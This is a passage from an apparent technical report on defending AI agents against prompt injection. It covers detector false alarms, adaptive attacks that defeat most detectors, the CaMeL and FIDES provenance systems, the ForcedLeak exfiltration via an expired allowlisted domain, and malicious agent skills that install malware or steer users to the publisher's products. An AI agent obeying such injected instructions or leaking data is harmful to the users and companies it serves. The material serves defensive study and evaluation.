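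PIGuard still flagged nearly three in ten harmless AgentDojo results. One of them was only the message "Password updated", which contains no instruction and none of the usual trigger words. The format seems partly responsible. When Liu removed the field names that software adds to tool results, PIGuard's false-positive rate on one set fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many injections as before. Protect AI's second detector flagged only 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo results, so a company can't estimate false alarms on tool results by testing a detector on prose.

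A single false alarm can also stop a whole task, because the agent may be unable to finish without the blocked tool result. The average AgentDojo task produces three or four tool results, and PIGuard would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks.

Sometimes an agent should read text that a detector has correctly flagged as a prompt injection. Copty and colleagues give the example of a security agent whose job is to analyse prompt injections. The same text would be out of place in a travel-planning agent's input, and the detector can't determine from the wording which agent will read it.

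Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare, as with the fraudulent emails in the earlier example. If one document in 1,000 contains an injection, and the detector catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, only about 9% of its alarms are real. With Horizon-Labs' 82.2% detection rate on AgentDojo and the same false-positive rate, the share would be 7.6%. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1%. The share also depends heavily on where the agent works. If one in ten of the CVs reaching a recruitment agent contained a hidden instruction, 92% of the first detector's alarms would be real.

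### Attackers who try again

A detector that misses 1% of injections would give an attacker the 63% chance of success in 100 independent attempts calculated earlier. Real attempts are rarely independent, though. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so sending one email 100 times is no better than sending it once. Slightly different versions of an email also tend to pass or fail together, which makes the chance lower than 63%. An attacker who learns from each refusal can raise it. Once a text gets past a detector, it will probably get past the same detector at other companies.

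Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show that real results can be far from what the formula predicts. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the model while it operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight. Some of the test situations were probably easy to attack and in others almost every attack failed, so most of the later attempts achieved nothing.

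Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, compared fixed attacks with an adaptive one. They planted requests in documents to make a small model, Qwen3-4B, add something harmful to its answer, such as a phishing link or a false error message. The fixed attack used the same well-known template each time. In the adaptive attack, a second language model rewrote the injection after each failure, based on whether the defence had blocked it or the model had ignored it. The table gives averages over 13 datasets. The task score measures how well the model did its normal work without an attack.

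| Defence | Task score without attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 72% | 99% |
| PromptArmor | 0.74 | 58% | 92% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.66 | 25% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 0.72 | 22% | 79% |
| DataSentinel | 0.55 | 12% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 0.15 | 0% | 1% |

Attention Tracker, which looks for shifts in a model's attention, stopped nearly every attack, but mostly by blocking everything the model was given to read. The same is partly true of DataSentinel, which blocked most of the harmless long documents. The other three defences let the model work but stopped few of the adaptive attacks.

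PromptArmor's 92% is hard to reconcile with its developers' results. In tests by Shi and colleagues, an automated attack that adapted to PromptArmor succeeded only 0.34% of the time. A stronger adaptive attack can't fully explain the difference, because PromptArmor also did badly against PIArena's fixed attack. The choice of guard model may matter, and the test does too. When Geng and colleagues ran PromptArmor on AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 42% to 6%. AgentDojo's injections order the agent to take an unrelated action, which is easier to notice than a request to add a link to an answer.

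Attackers won't always get the feedback that PIArena's attacker had, but anyone can download Prompt Guard or PIGuard and test attacks on a private copy, as Graham feared spammers would do with a shared filter. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers got past all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the defences' original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

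### What developers report about their own models

Developers also train the models themselves to ignore injected instructions, and publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. These results measure how often attacks succeed against the model, sometimes with extra safeguards, so they aren't directly comparable with a detector's miss rate.

Anthropic's figures improved quickly in 2026. In February, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but with the graphical interface, attacks succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts, even with safeguards. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports no successful attacks against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.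 In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

OpenAI distinguishes attacks by the user from attacks hidden in content the model reads. As of August 2026, users' attempts to override the developer's instructions worked on GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files or tool results worked 3.77% of the time, roughly 75 times as often. The rates for two other versions of GPT-5.6 were 3.32% and 2.94%.

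These are large improvements, but each company chose its own tests. Geng and colleagues tested somewhat older models and found much higher attack success rates. An undisguised request in a document succeeded against GPT-5 70% of the time and against Claude Sonnet 4.5 31% of the time. However, Geng and colleagues counted a misleading addition to an answer as a success, while a browser test may count only harmful actions.

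No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence) if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet. But attackers don't choose at random, and they will concentrate on whatever the test left out.

### False claims that contain no instruction

Breitinger and colleagues study language models that help police examine a suspect's computer, where the suspect may have written much of the evidence. The suspect can plant either an instruction for the model or a false statement. Detectors look for instructions, so they miss false statements that contain none. DataSentinel, for example, flags text that stops its test model from repeating a key, so it can't detect a false statement that doesn't interfere with that task.

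Geng and colleagues tested defences by planting false information in documents that a model used to answer questions. Without a defence, the model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time. The rate was 81% with PIGuard, 82% with PromptArmor, 74% with Prompt Guard and 44% with DataSentinel. Attention Tracker reduced it to 1%, but the model then couldn't answer any questions, even without an attack.

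Planted claims don't always sway a model. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which comments stating that somebody had already audited the code made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight code-review models. A model can check code itself but often has no independent way to check a fact in a document.

The supplier's invoice is a case of this kind. Its note about a new bank account is false, but it doesn't tell the agent to ignore its instructions or do anything unusual, since paying invoices is the agent's job. A detector could identify the note as false only by checking the account number against a record that the sender can't change. Geng and colleagues cite a similar observation OpenAI made in 2026, that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (tricking people into helping). OpenAI concluded that stopping them without further context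 amounts to recognising misinformation.

### Can anyone solve the problem completely?

In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took much the same view that month in a post by David C, arguing that language models have no internal boundary between data and instructions. The centre advises organisations to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the harm it can do, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

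Both positions are judgements about how current models work, not proofs like Cohen's about viruses. The Decoder was more optimistic and suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection for browser agents. Opus 5's result is good evidence that training can make known kinds of attack much less likely to succeed. It doesn't resolve David C's objection, because a model that nearly always ignores injected instructions still receives them through the same channel as the user's instructions.

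A company can accept that objection and still have good reasons to run a detector. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every detector they tried, consider them useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. Many real attacks may be of this kind. The invoice campaign that Sublime Security reported in October 2026 hid its instruction in invisible characters. A simple rule can find these, though it has to make an exception for the Welsh flag emoji, which also contains invisible characters.

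Detectors also help when the model itself sometimes resists injections. Suppose a detector misses 1% of injections and the agent follows one in five of those. Each attempt then has a 0.2% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 18%, compared with 63% if the agent followed every injection the detector missed. The real benefit could be smaller, because an attacker may be able to write a single text that defeats both defences. But toning down an injection to get past the detector may also make the agent less likely to obey it, just as a spammer who weakens the sales pitch gets fewer replies.

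These benefits depend on the false-positive rate. Liu advises developers to test a detector on their own agent's tool results and count how many tasks it would block. Of the 15 detectors in that study, Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half of the fixed attacks on each agent benchmark with almost no false alarms. Liu recommends combining even the best of them with defences that don't rely on recognising attacks, such as CaMeL and FIDES, which restrict what untrusted text can make an agent do.

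## Tracking whose authority an AI agent acts on

Under David C's rule, an agent should have only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is handling. Some systems rely on the model itself to respect the text's origin, while others, including CaMeL and FIDES, enforce the rule in ordinary code that a prompt injection can't rewrite.

### Asking the model to respect origin

The software that runs an agent can usually distinguish the user's text from text it fetched from an email or web page. Copty and colleagues describe four ways to make this difference clear to the model.

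Spotlighting marks outside text, for instance by putting a special character between the words, and instructs the model to treat the marked text only as data. The instruction hierarchy trains a model to follow the more privileged source when instructions conflict, so the developer's instructions outrank a web page's. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to follow only the instruction part. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that do the authorized task over answers that follow an injection.

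StruQ's separation of instructions from data resembles the one that protects databases, but it relies on training the model to ignore instructions in the data part, and an attacker can search for wording that gets around that training. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks on StruQ combined with the instruction hierarchy succeeded 100% of the time.

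### Planning before reading

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the notes from Monday's meeting and email the summary to Bob. A colleague has pasted a customer's message into the notes, and the message contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the summary to eve@rival.example. An ordinary agent reads this instruction along with the rest of the notes and may call its email tool with Eve's address.

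In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the employee's request and chooses which tools to call, but never receives the notes. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. The privileged model gets only a label for the summary, such as "summary-1", which it passes to the email tool. Eve's line reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything.

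This protects the agent's plan but not the data it uses. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in his design. If Bob's address is in the notes, the privileged model has to get it from the quarantined model, and Eve's line may cause that model to return her address instead. The agent then follows its plan exactly but sends the email to Eve.

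The researchers' own system, CaMeL, has the privileged model write its plan as a short program, along these lines:

```
notes = read_notes("Monday")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", notes)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records which values each new value was derived from. Before sending the email, it checks this record against a policy. In this example, the decision to send and the recipient must come from a trusted source, but the body can come from anywhere.

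| Part of the email call | Employee typed Bob's address | Agent took the address from the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to send | Employee's request, trusted | Employee's request, trusted |
| Recipient | Employee's request, trusted | Notes, untrusted |
| Body | Notes, untrusted | Notes, untrusted |
| Result | CaMeL sends the email | CaMeL refuses or asks the employee |

CaMeL blocks the call in the last column even if the quarantined model found Bob's real address. It doesn't check whether the address looks suspicious, so Eve can't get around the block by rewording her line. The employee can avoid the block by typing the address or letting the agent look it up in a contact list that outsiders can't edit.

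### FIDES and its two labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any input is, and only people who may read every input may read the result. For example, if Bob, Carol and the employee may read the notes, and Bob, Dan and the employee may read a budget, only Bob and the employee may read a summary of both.

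FIDES applies two basic policies to these labels. An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if untrusted data didn't influence that action. It may send information only to people allowed to read it. The second policy would also stop the email to Eve, since she isn't one of the notes' permitted readers.

If the agent read the notes directly, FIDES would have to treat all the agent's later decisions as influenced by them. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can open the variable, but the policy may then block its later actions. Or it can ask a quarantined model a question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, and the quarantined model can answer only yes or no. An attacker may be able to control the answer, but can't fit a new instruction into it.

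### Rules on tool calls

CaMeL and FIDES require a specially designed agent. Progent can be simpler to add, because it can sit between an existing agent and its model and check each tool call against a list of rules. In the meeting notes example, a rule could allow the email tool only when the recipient is bob@firm.example. A call to email Eve would then fail, although Progent doesn't track where her address came from.

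Somebody has to write that rule, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, whereas an agent gets a new task with every request. Progent can have a language model write the rules based on the user's request, and *Progent* (2025) includes prompts for updating them after a tool returns a result. The rules might need updating if Bob's address were in the notes. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a result containing an injection could cause Progent to loosen its own rules.

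Adding provenance tracking to such a system is difficult. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a monitor outside the model can observe each tool's inputs and outputs, but not how the model turned untrusted text into an argument for the next call.

An agent could also get approval for one email and then try to send a different one. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) prevents this by tying each approval to an exact request, including the recipient, the sender and the version of the document. The approval contains a code computed from these details with a secret key. Just before sending the email, a separate program recomputes the code and refuses the request if anything has changed. The agent can't get around this check because only that program can reach the email service.

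### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, excluding cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, and the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
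| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of its tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with the same checks. Hiding untrusted text in variables, as FIDES does, therefore recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better and raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

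The zero results partly from how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a field untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but a company has to decide which fields to trust before seeing the attacks.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 67% of them without policy checks and 37.5% with them. The checks stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but without them attacks succeeded in only one of 240 runs. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the plan never called. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another system that plans first. Adding label checks reduced successful attacks from four in 949 runs to none, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%.

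In these tests, planning before reading provided most of the security, while the checks on data caused most of the lost work. The checks are still needed. Many AgentDojo attacks are attempts to add an action to the plan, but an attacker who knows this won't work can try to change the data instead, as Eve does with Bob's address.

Several systems from 2026 reduce task completion less. In Ma and Schmid's tests with GPT-4o-mini, SecureClaw cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 31.5% to 0.6%. The share of tasks completed fell from 70% to 61% without attacks but rose from 47% to 57% under attack. *Environment Steering* (2026), whose method also enforces rules on data flow, reports that average task success on AgentDojo rose by 12.7 percentage points across five models while attack success fell by 23.7 points. However, one model, Kimi K2.5, was already nearly perfect, and the rules blocked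 some of its safe actions.

*APPA* (2026) gives the agent guidance on how to continue after a refusal. In one set of tests, it completed 69–77% of tasks with no successful attack, compared with 36–45% for a version of FIDES. APPA's developers configured that version themselves, and FIDES might have done better with a different configuration.

These designs also use more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with CaMeL, the median AgentDojo task took 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as with no defence. The difference can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a CaMeL design used 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. In the same paper, a FIDES design used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every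 step.

CaMeL also needs better tool documentation, because its planning model writes code to process a tool's results before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore adds the format of the results to each tool's description, but presents this as a modest job that developers need to do only once.

### False data and instructions in documents

Provenance tracking doesn't show whether data is true. In the meeting example, the customer's message could cause the quarantined model to write a misleading summary, or none at all, and the agent would still be allowed to send the result to Bob. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require the body of the agent's message to be trusted. The agent then couldn't send anyone a summary of outside text.

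Attackers can also mislead an agent through what appears on its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice, which can trick an agent into clicking it without changing the agent's plan. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code stopped simple fake banners but not more elaborate ones.

A strict policy would block payment of the supplier's invoice if the account number came from the email, even if the invoice was genuine. The agent would have to take the number from the company's list of verified accounts.

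Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in outside text. In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES blocks most of these tasks because it treats the agent's decisions as untrusted once the agent has read the file. In the banking and Slack settings, more than 40% of the tasks depend on what the agent reads while carrying them out.

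Garby and colleagues use endorsement, an explicit step that changes a piece of data from untrusted to trusted. Their agent, Randori, decides which data to endorse when it writes its plan, before it reads any outside data. With GPT-5.2 and checks always on, it completed 75% of the 16 banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate, but the small number of tasks means the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

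Without endorsement, Randori blocked that attack but completed fewer tasks, and its score with the model Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%. Garby and colleagues argue that the attack marks a limit of tracking information flow, because the user authorized payment according to the file, and only judging the file's contents could reveal the fraud. *Environment Steering* reports a similar limit on the AgentDyn test, where the same document contains both the injection and information the agent needs. No source is trustworthy in that case, so the system falls back on rules about content.

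### How untrusted labels spread

Cautious labelling marks more and more data as untrusted over time. Researchers call this problem label creep, and it made Cohen's flow lists hard to use. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an extreme case in Argus, a system that tracks sensitive data through a computer's files and programs. Once a tool has read a secret and passed its output to the agent, Argus marks the agent and every command it runs for the rest of the session.

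One response is to keep a label only if the data seems to have influenced the result. *Sightline* (2026) estimates this influence. In a test on AgentDojo, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and no attack got past the policy, but it missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. Because the estimate can be wrong, this approach gives up some of the certainty that made labels attractive.

Dropping a claim's source label by mistake can lead an agent to believe something false. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a coding assistant that remembers facts and gives less weight to those from untrusted sources. When a web page falsely stated that a project had moved to the database MongoDB, the assistant ignored it. When the same claim arrived through a trusted tool, the assistant believed it every time, unless the claim kept its original label. The same caution also led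 the assistant to reject a true correction from an untrusted source.

A model's own summaries pose a similar problem. *APEX* (2026) points out that the label has to stay attached when the model rephrases the text. If the software labels everything the model writes after reading untrusted text, label creep returns.

Ordinary programming mistakes can also break the tracking. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated text as trusted if a program built it by inserting an untrusted value into a template. They also found that a program could leak a secret by skipping a step. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its old value and its "public" label, even though it now reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues wrote Randori in a language whose label rules they had proved sound with a proof checker, which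 rules out this type of mistake. The proof doesn't help if a developer labels a source wrongly or the agent endorses the wrong data.

### Approving actions

When a policy blocks an action, the system can ask the user for permission. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that this may tire users, and Willison fears that people who get too many requests will approve everything. Users also have to spot a false address or a misleading document before they approve a request, and the attack may have made that difficult.

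Kolluri and colleagues reply that ordinary agents need even more approvals than agents restricted by labels. Products such as GitHub Copilot already require approval for consequential actions, because the software can't determine which are safe. Earlier studies compared agents restricted by labels with ordinary agents that could act freely, which made labels look more burdensome than they would be in practice.

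Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals each agent needed on AgentDojo when running the model o3-mini. The ordinary agent needed about 48 over the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. Their agent, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning, needed about 17. It completed 59% of the tasks with no approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the ordinary agent.

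Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once and let the agent complete them all. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item, that approval covers it too. The researchers assumed that users would reject harmful requests and didn't test real people, so their results show how often an agent would interrupt someone but not how well that person would decide.

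### The five-dollar domain

A policy can also fail because its list of trusted destinations is out of date. In 2025, researchers at Noma Labs, part of an AI security company, found a flaw they called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, the AI agent platform of the business software company Salesforce. Their report, reposted by Nytro (2025) as *ForcedLeak*, explains how the flaw worked.

Many companies have a web form that lets potential customers send their details to Salesforce. Anyone can fill it in, and the description field holds up to 42,000 characters. The researchers used this field for a prompt injection, entering text that the agent would treat as instructions. When an employee asked the agent to answer the customer's questions, it also collected other customers' email addresses and put them into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then send the email addresses to the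 image's server when it tried to load the image.

Salesforce had an allowlist of domains from which the browser could load images. The list included my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration Salesforce had let expire. The researchers bought the domain for $5, and the browser sent them the data because it was still on the list.

As with the supplier's stolen mailbox, the name was correct, but someone other than the trusted party was using it. A policy that let an agent send customer data to any listed domain would have failed in the same way. Stopping the agent from acting on untrusted text would have prevented this attack even with the outdated list. As a related safeguard, Argus sends a request for a further check if the program has handled sensitive data, even if the allowlist permits the request.

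Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, on 8 September, began restricting where its agents could send output, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. The restriction relies on a list of trusted web addresses, so somebody still has to remove a domain from it before the domain's registration lapses.

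## Verified senders, skills and tools for AI agents

Systems such as FIDES can restrict an agent based on who sent a text, but the sender must be verified first. For email, developers can reuse SPF, DKIM and DMARC. They are also adapting malware scanning and digital signatures to the add-ons that agents install and the requests that agents send to websites.

### Agent inboxes that check the sender

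AgentMail provides email inboxes for AI agents. According to its page *Why are my emails not showing up?*, it drops a message if SPF or DKIM explicitly fails, or if DMARC fails and the domain's policy is stricter than "none". If a message has no authentication results, it delivers the message with the label "unauthenticated", because some legitimate senders haven't set up the checks.

This stops a forger who types the supplier's address into the From line, but only if the supplier has set up authentication. Otherwise, the forged invoice still arrives, and the agent's developer has to decide what the agent may do with an unauthenticated message.

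The rule is stricter than DMARC, which requires only one of the two checks to pass. AgentMail would therefore drop a genuine message from the bank if the sports club's forwarding had broken SPF, even though the message passed DMARC. The sender gets no failure notice, and its mail server may report a successful delivery.

AgentMail lists phishing and spam among the threats its checks address, but a stranger who sets up SPF and DKIM for a new domain will pass them. A developer can also have the agent act only on messages from an allowlist of senders. This would stop the stranger, and it would have stopped EchoLeak if Copilot had ignored mail from unlisted outsiders. But an agent with such a list can't answer a new customer. Also, if the list names ann@supplier.example, DMARC verifies only supplier.example, so the agent relies on the supplier's mail server to stop other users from writing as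 Ann.

Neither measure helps when a real contact passes on hostile text. Suppose Ann forwards a customer's complaint and adds, "Can you deal with this?" The complaint contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to send the customer list to another address. Every check passes because Ann did send the message, but she wrote only five words of it. The same can happen when she quotes an earlier email or attaches a document. The agent would need a separate label for each part of the message to treat the complaint differently from Ann's request, and email has no reliable way to mark where quoted text begins. AgentMail doesn't report how many attacks its checks have stopped.

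### Malicious skills

Agents can also take instructions from add-ons called skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, SKILL.md, and often some scripts. The agent reads the instructions when a user's request matches the skill's description. One marketplace, skills.sh, listed over 1.3 million skills in October 2026 (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, *Skill or Threat?*, 2026). ClawHub, the marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw, had about 67,000 in May.

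The share of skills found to be malicious varies widely between investigations. An audit by Koi Research found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). The security company Snyk confirmed 76 of 3,984 skills as malicious, or 1.9%, according to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 of 98,380, or 0.16%.

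The investigators used different standards of proof and examined different marketplaces at different times. A few attackers who publish many skills can also change the result a great deal. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 81% of them.

Most of the 703 included instructions for the agent to install malware presented as a required program. A skill advertised as working with Google Workspace, for example, listed a program called "openclaw-agent" as a requirement and included instructions for the agent to download and run it. Guo and colleagues compare this to a phishing email that urges a person to install an urgent security update, except that here the agent follows the instructions.

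### What the scanners caught and missed

ClawHub responded in February 2026 by checking every skill with VirusTotal, a Google service that combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes the process. ClawHub computes a hash of each skill and looks for it in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, it uploads the skill for analysis by VirusTotal's Code Insight tool. ClawHub approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day.

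Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills available on ClawHub between February and May. Two installed programs that steal data from Macs. Another hid its malicious command at the start of a file and added 22 megabytes of padding after it, because many scanners skip very large files.

The other two skills used no malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers. Before answering any question, it had the agent download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet, and the publisher bought a new token cheaply before giving any to them. A virus scanner has little to detect in such skills, because the harm comes from instructions that serve the publisher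 rather than the user.

To test scanners on a wider range of attacks, Guo and colleagues had a language model insert known attacks into harmless skills. They ran each result with a real agent in an isolated environment and kept the 3,214 skills whose attacks worked. Adding the 703 real skills and 27 test samples from existing tools brought the total to 3,944 malicious skills, which they compared with 4,000 harmless ones.

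| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (uses a language model) | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (with its language model) | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26.2% | 31.4% |
| DataSentinel | 99.7% | 99.5% |

VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the real skills but only about 7% of the others. It recognised nearly every real skill that delivered malware, but only 3 of the 33 that stole passwords or keys by other means. The 87.9% mainly reflects the attacks that were common on ClawHub when the researchers collected their samples, and an adaptive attacker can switch to the kinds that VirusTotal misses.

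Attacks written in plain language were harder for most scanners to detect than malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese company Tencent, caught 99.2% of the skills that contained malicious code but 74.8% of those with the attack in their instructions. When the instructions told the agent to put biased or false material in its answers, the rate fell to 35.8%. Harmless skills also tell an agent what role to play and what to write, so a scanner has to judge whether those instructions fit the skill's stated purpose.

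Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the plain-language attacks, but if ClawHub's harmless skills resemble those in the test, it would wrongly flag more than 15,000 of them, creating a lot of work for the marketplace. The detectors built for prompt injection did no better. DataSentinel flagged almost everything, probably because it is designed to detect instructions and skills consist largely of them.

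Running several scanners doesn't settle whether a skill is safe, because they rarely agree. *Context Matters* (2026) found that at least one of five scanners flagged 19.29% of 27,111 skills from skills.sh, but only 33 skills were flagged by all five. To check whether scanners were describing the same risks in different words, Gao and colleagues translated the reports of four scanners on 386 skills into common categories. Even then, 79.9% of the risks appeared in only one scanner's report.

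ClawHub also uses a language model to weigh the evidence. OpenClaw says the model receives the results of VirusTotal, a check for dangerous code patterns, and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for risks such as hidden instructions. It also receives information about the skill's origin and any past moderation. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, report that the model classified 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14. For the 50 that no scanner had flagged, the model relied on other evidence, such as the skill's origin. Nobody has published a human check of these classifications, so they don't show which scanner was right.

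### Signing skills and verifying publishers

NVIDIA now signs the skills it publishes, which it describes as an experiment. Each skill gets a digital signature that covers all its files and a "skill card" listing its author, dependencies and known risks. A user who downloads the skill can check the files against NVIDIA's root certificate. However, NVIDIA's suggested command for this check ignores unsigned files, so it may miss a file that someone has added to the folder.

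ClawHub also gives each skill a card, and itself verifies the publisher and source instead of relying on the publisher's description. As of June 2026, it had proposed signing the skills but had not yet done so. Knowing the publisher helps most against bulk attacks. Banning the two busiest accounts would have removed 569 of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, though the account owners could open new accounts.

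The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools, such as a calendar or a database. Programs that offer these tools are called MCP servers, and they have their own registry. According to the MCP documentation, a publisher who wants to use a name based on example.com must prove control of that domain by adding a DNS record or hosting a file there. Publishers can also use a name based on their GitHub account. To publish under an organisation's GitHub name, they must be one of its owners, as ordinary membership is no longer enough.

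The Model Context Protocol registry, which is still in preview, holds descriptions of servers, not their code. According to the protocol's tutorial, when a server runs on a remote computer, the registry verifies that the publisher controls the server's name but not its web address. A user therefore learns who published the listing, but not whether that publisher runs the server.

Signing has the same limits for skills as for other software, where publishers have unknowingly signed malicious code. A signature also doesn't cover text that a skill downloads later, which an agent may follow. If money-radar's publisher had signed it, the signature would have stayed valid each time the publisher changed the product list on its website. Neither NVIDIA nor the MCP documentation reports whether these measures have reduced the number of malicious add-ons.

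### Web Bot Auth

Websites also have trouble verifying which agents are visiting them. A program can claim to be a well-known company's agent by putting that agent's name in its request, much as a forger can put any sender address in an email. Websites can check the internet address the request came from, but agents often run on rented cloud computers whose addresses other customers also use.

Web Bot Auth lets agents sign their requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works. The agent's operator, agent.example, creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a standard location on its website. When the agent visits shop.example, it adds three header fields to its request, here in simplified form:

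```
GET /brackets HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=(time); expires=(time); keyid=(key); tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=(digital signature)
```

The first field shows where to find the public key. The second lists what the agent has signed, which here is the shop's domain ("@authority") and the address in the first field. It also identifies the key and gives the digital signature's expiry time. The shop downloads the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the digital signature in the third field. If the check succeeds, the shop knows that whoever sent the request had a digital signature made with one of agent.example's keys. It can then apply its own rules, such as allowing agent.example 100 requests a minute.

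Like DKIM, the protocol is open to replay attacks. The signature in this example doesn't cover the page, the action or the contents of the request, so anyone who obtains a copy could attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can prevent most replays by signing more of the request. If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its website, but shops that saved a copy of the public key will accept signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh that copy.

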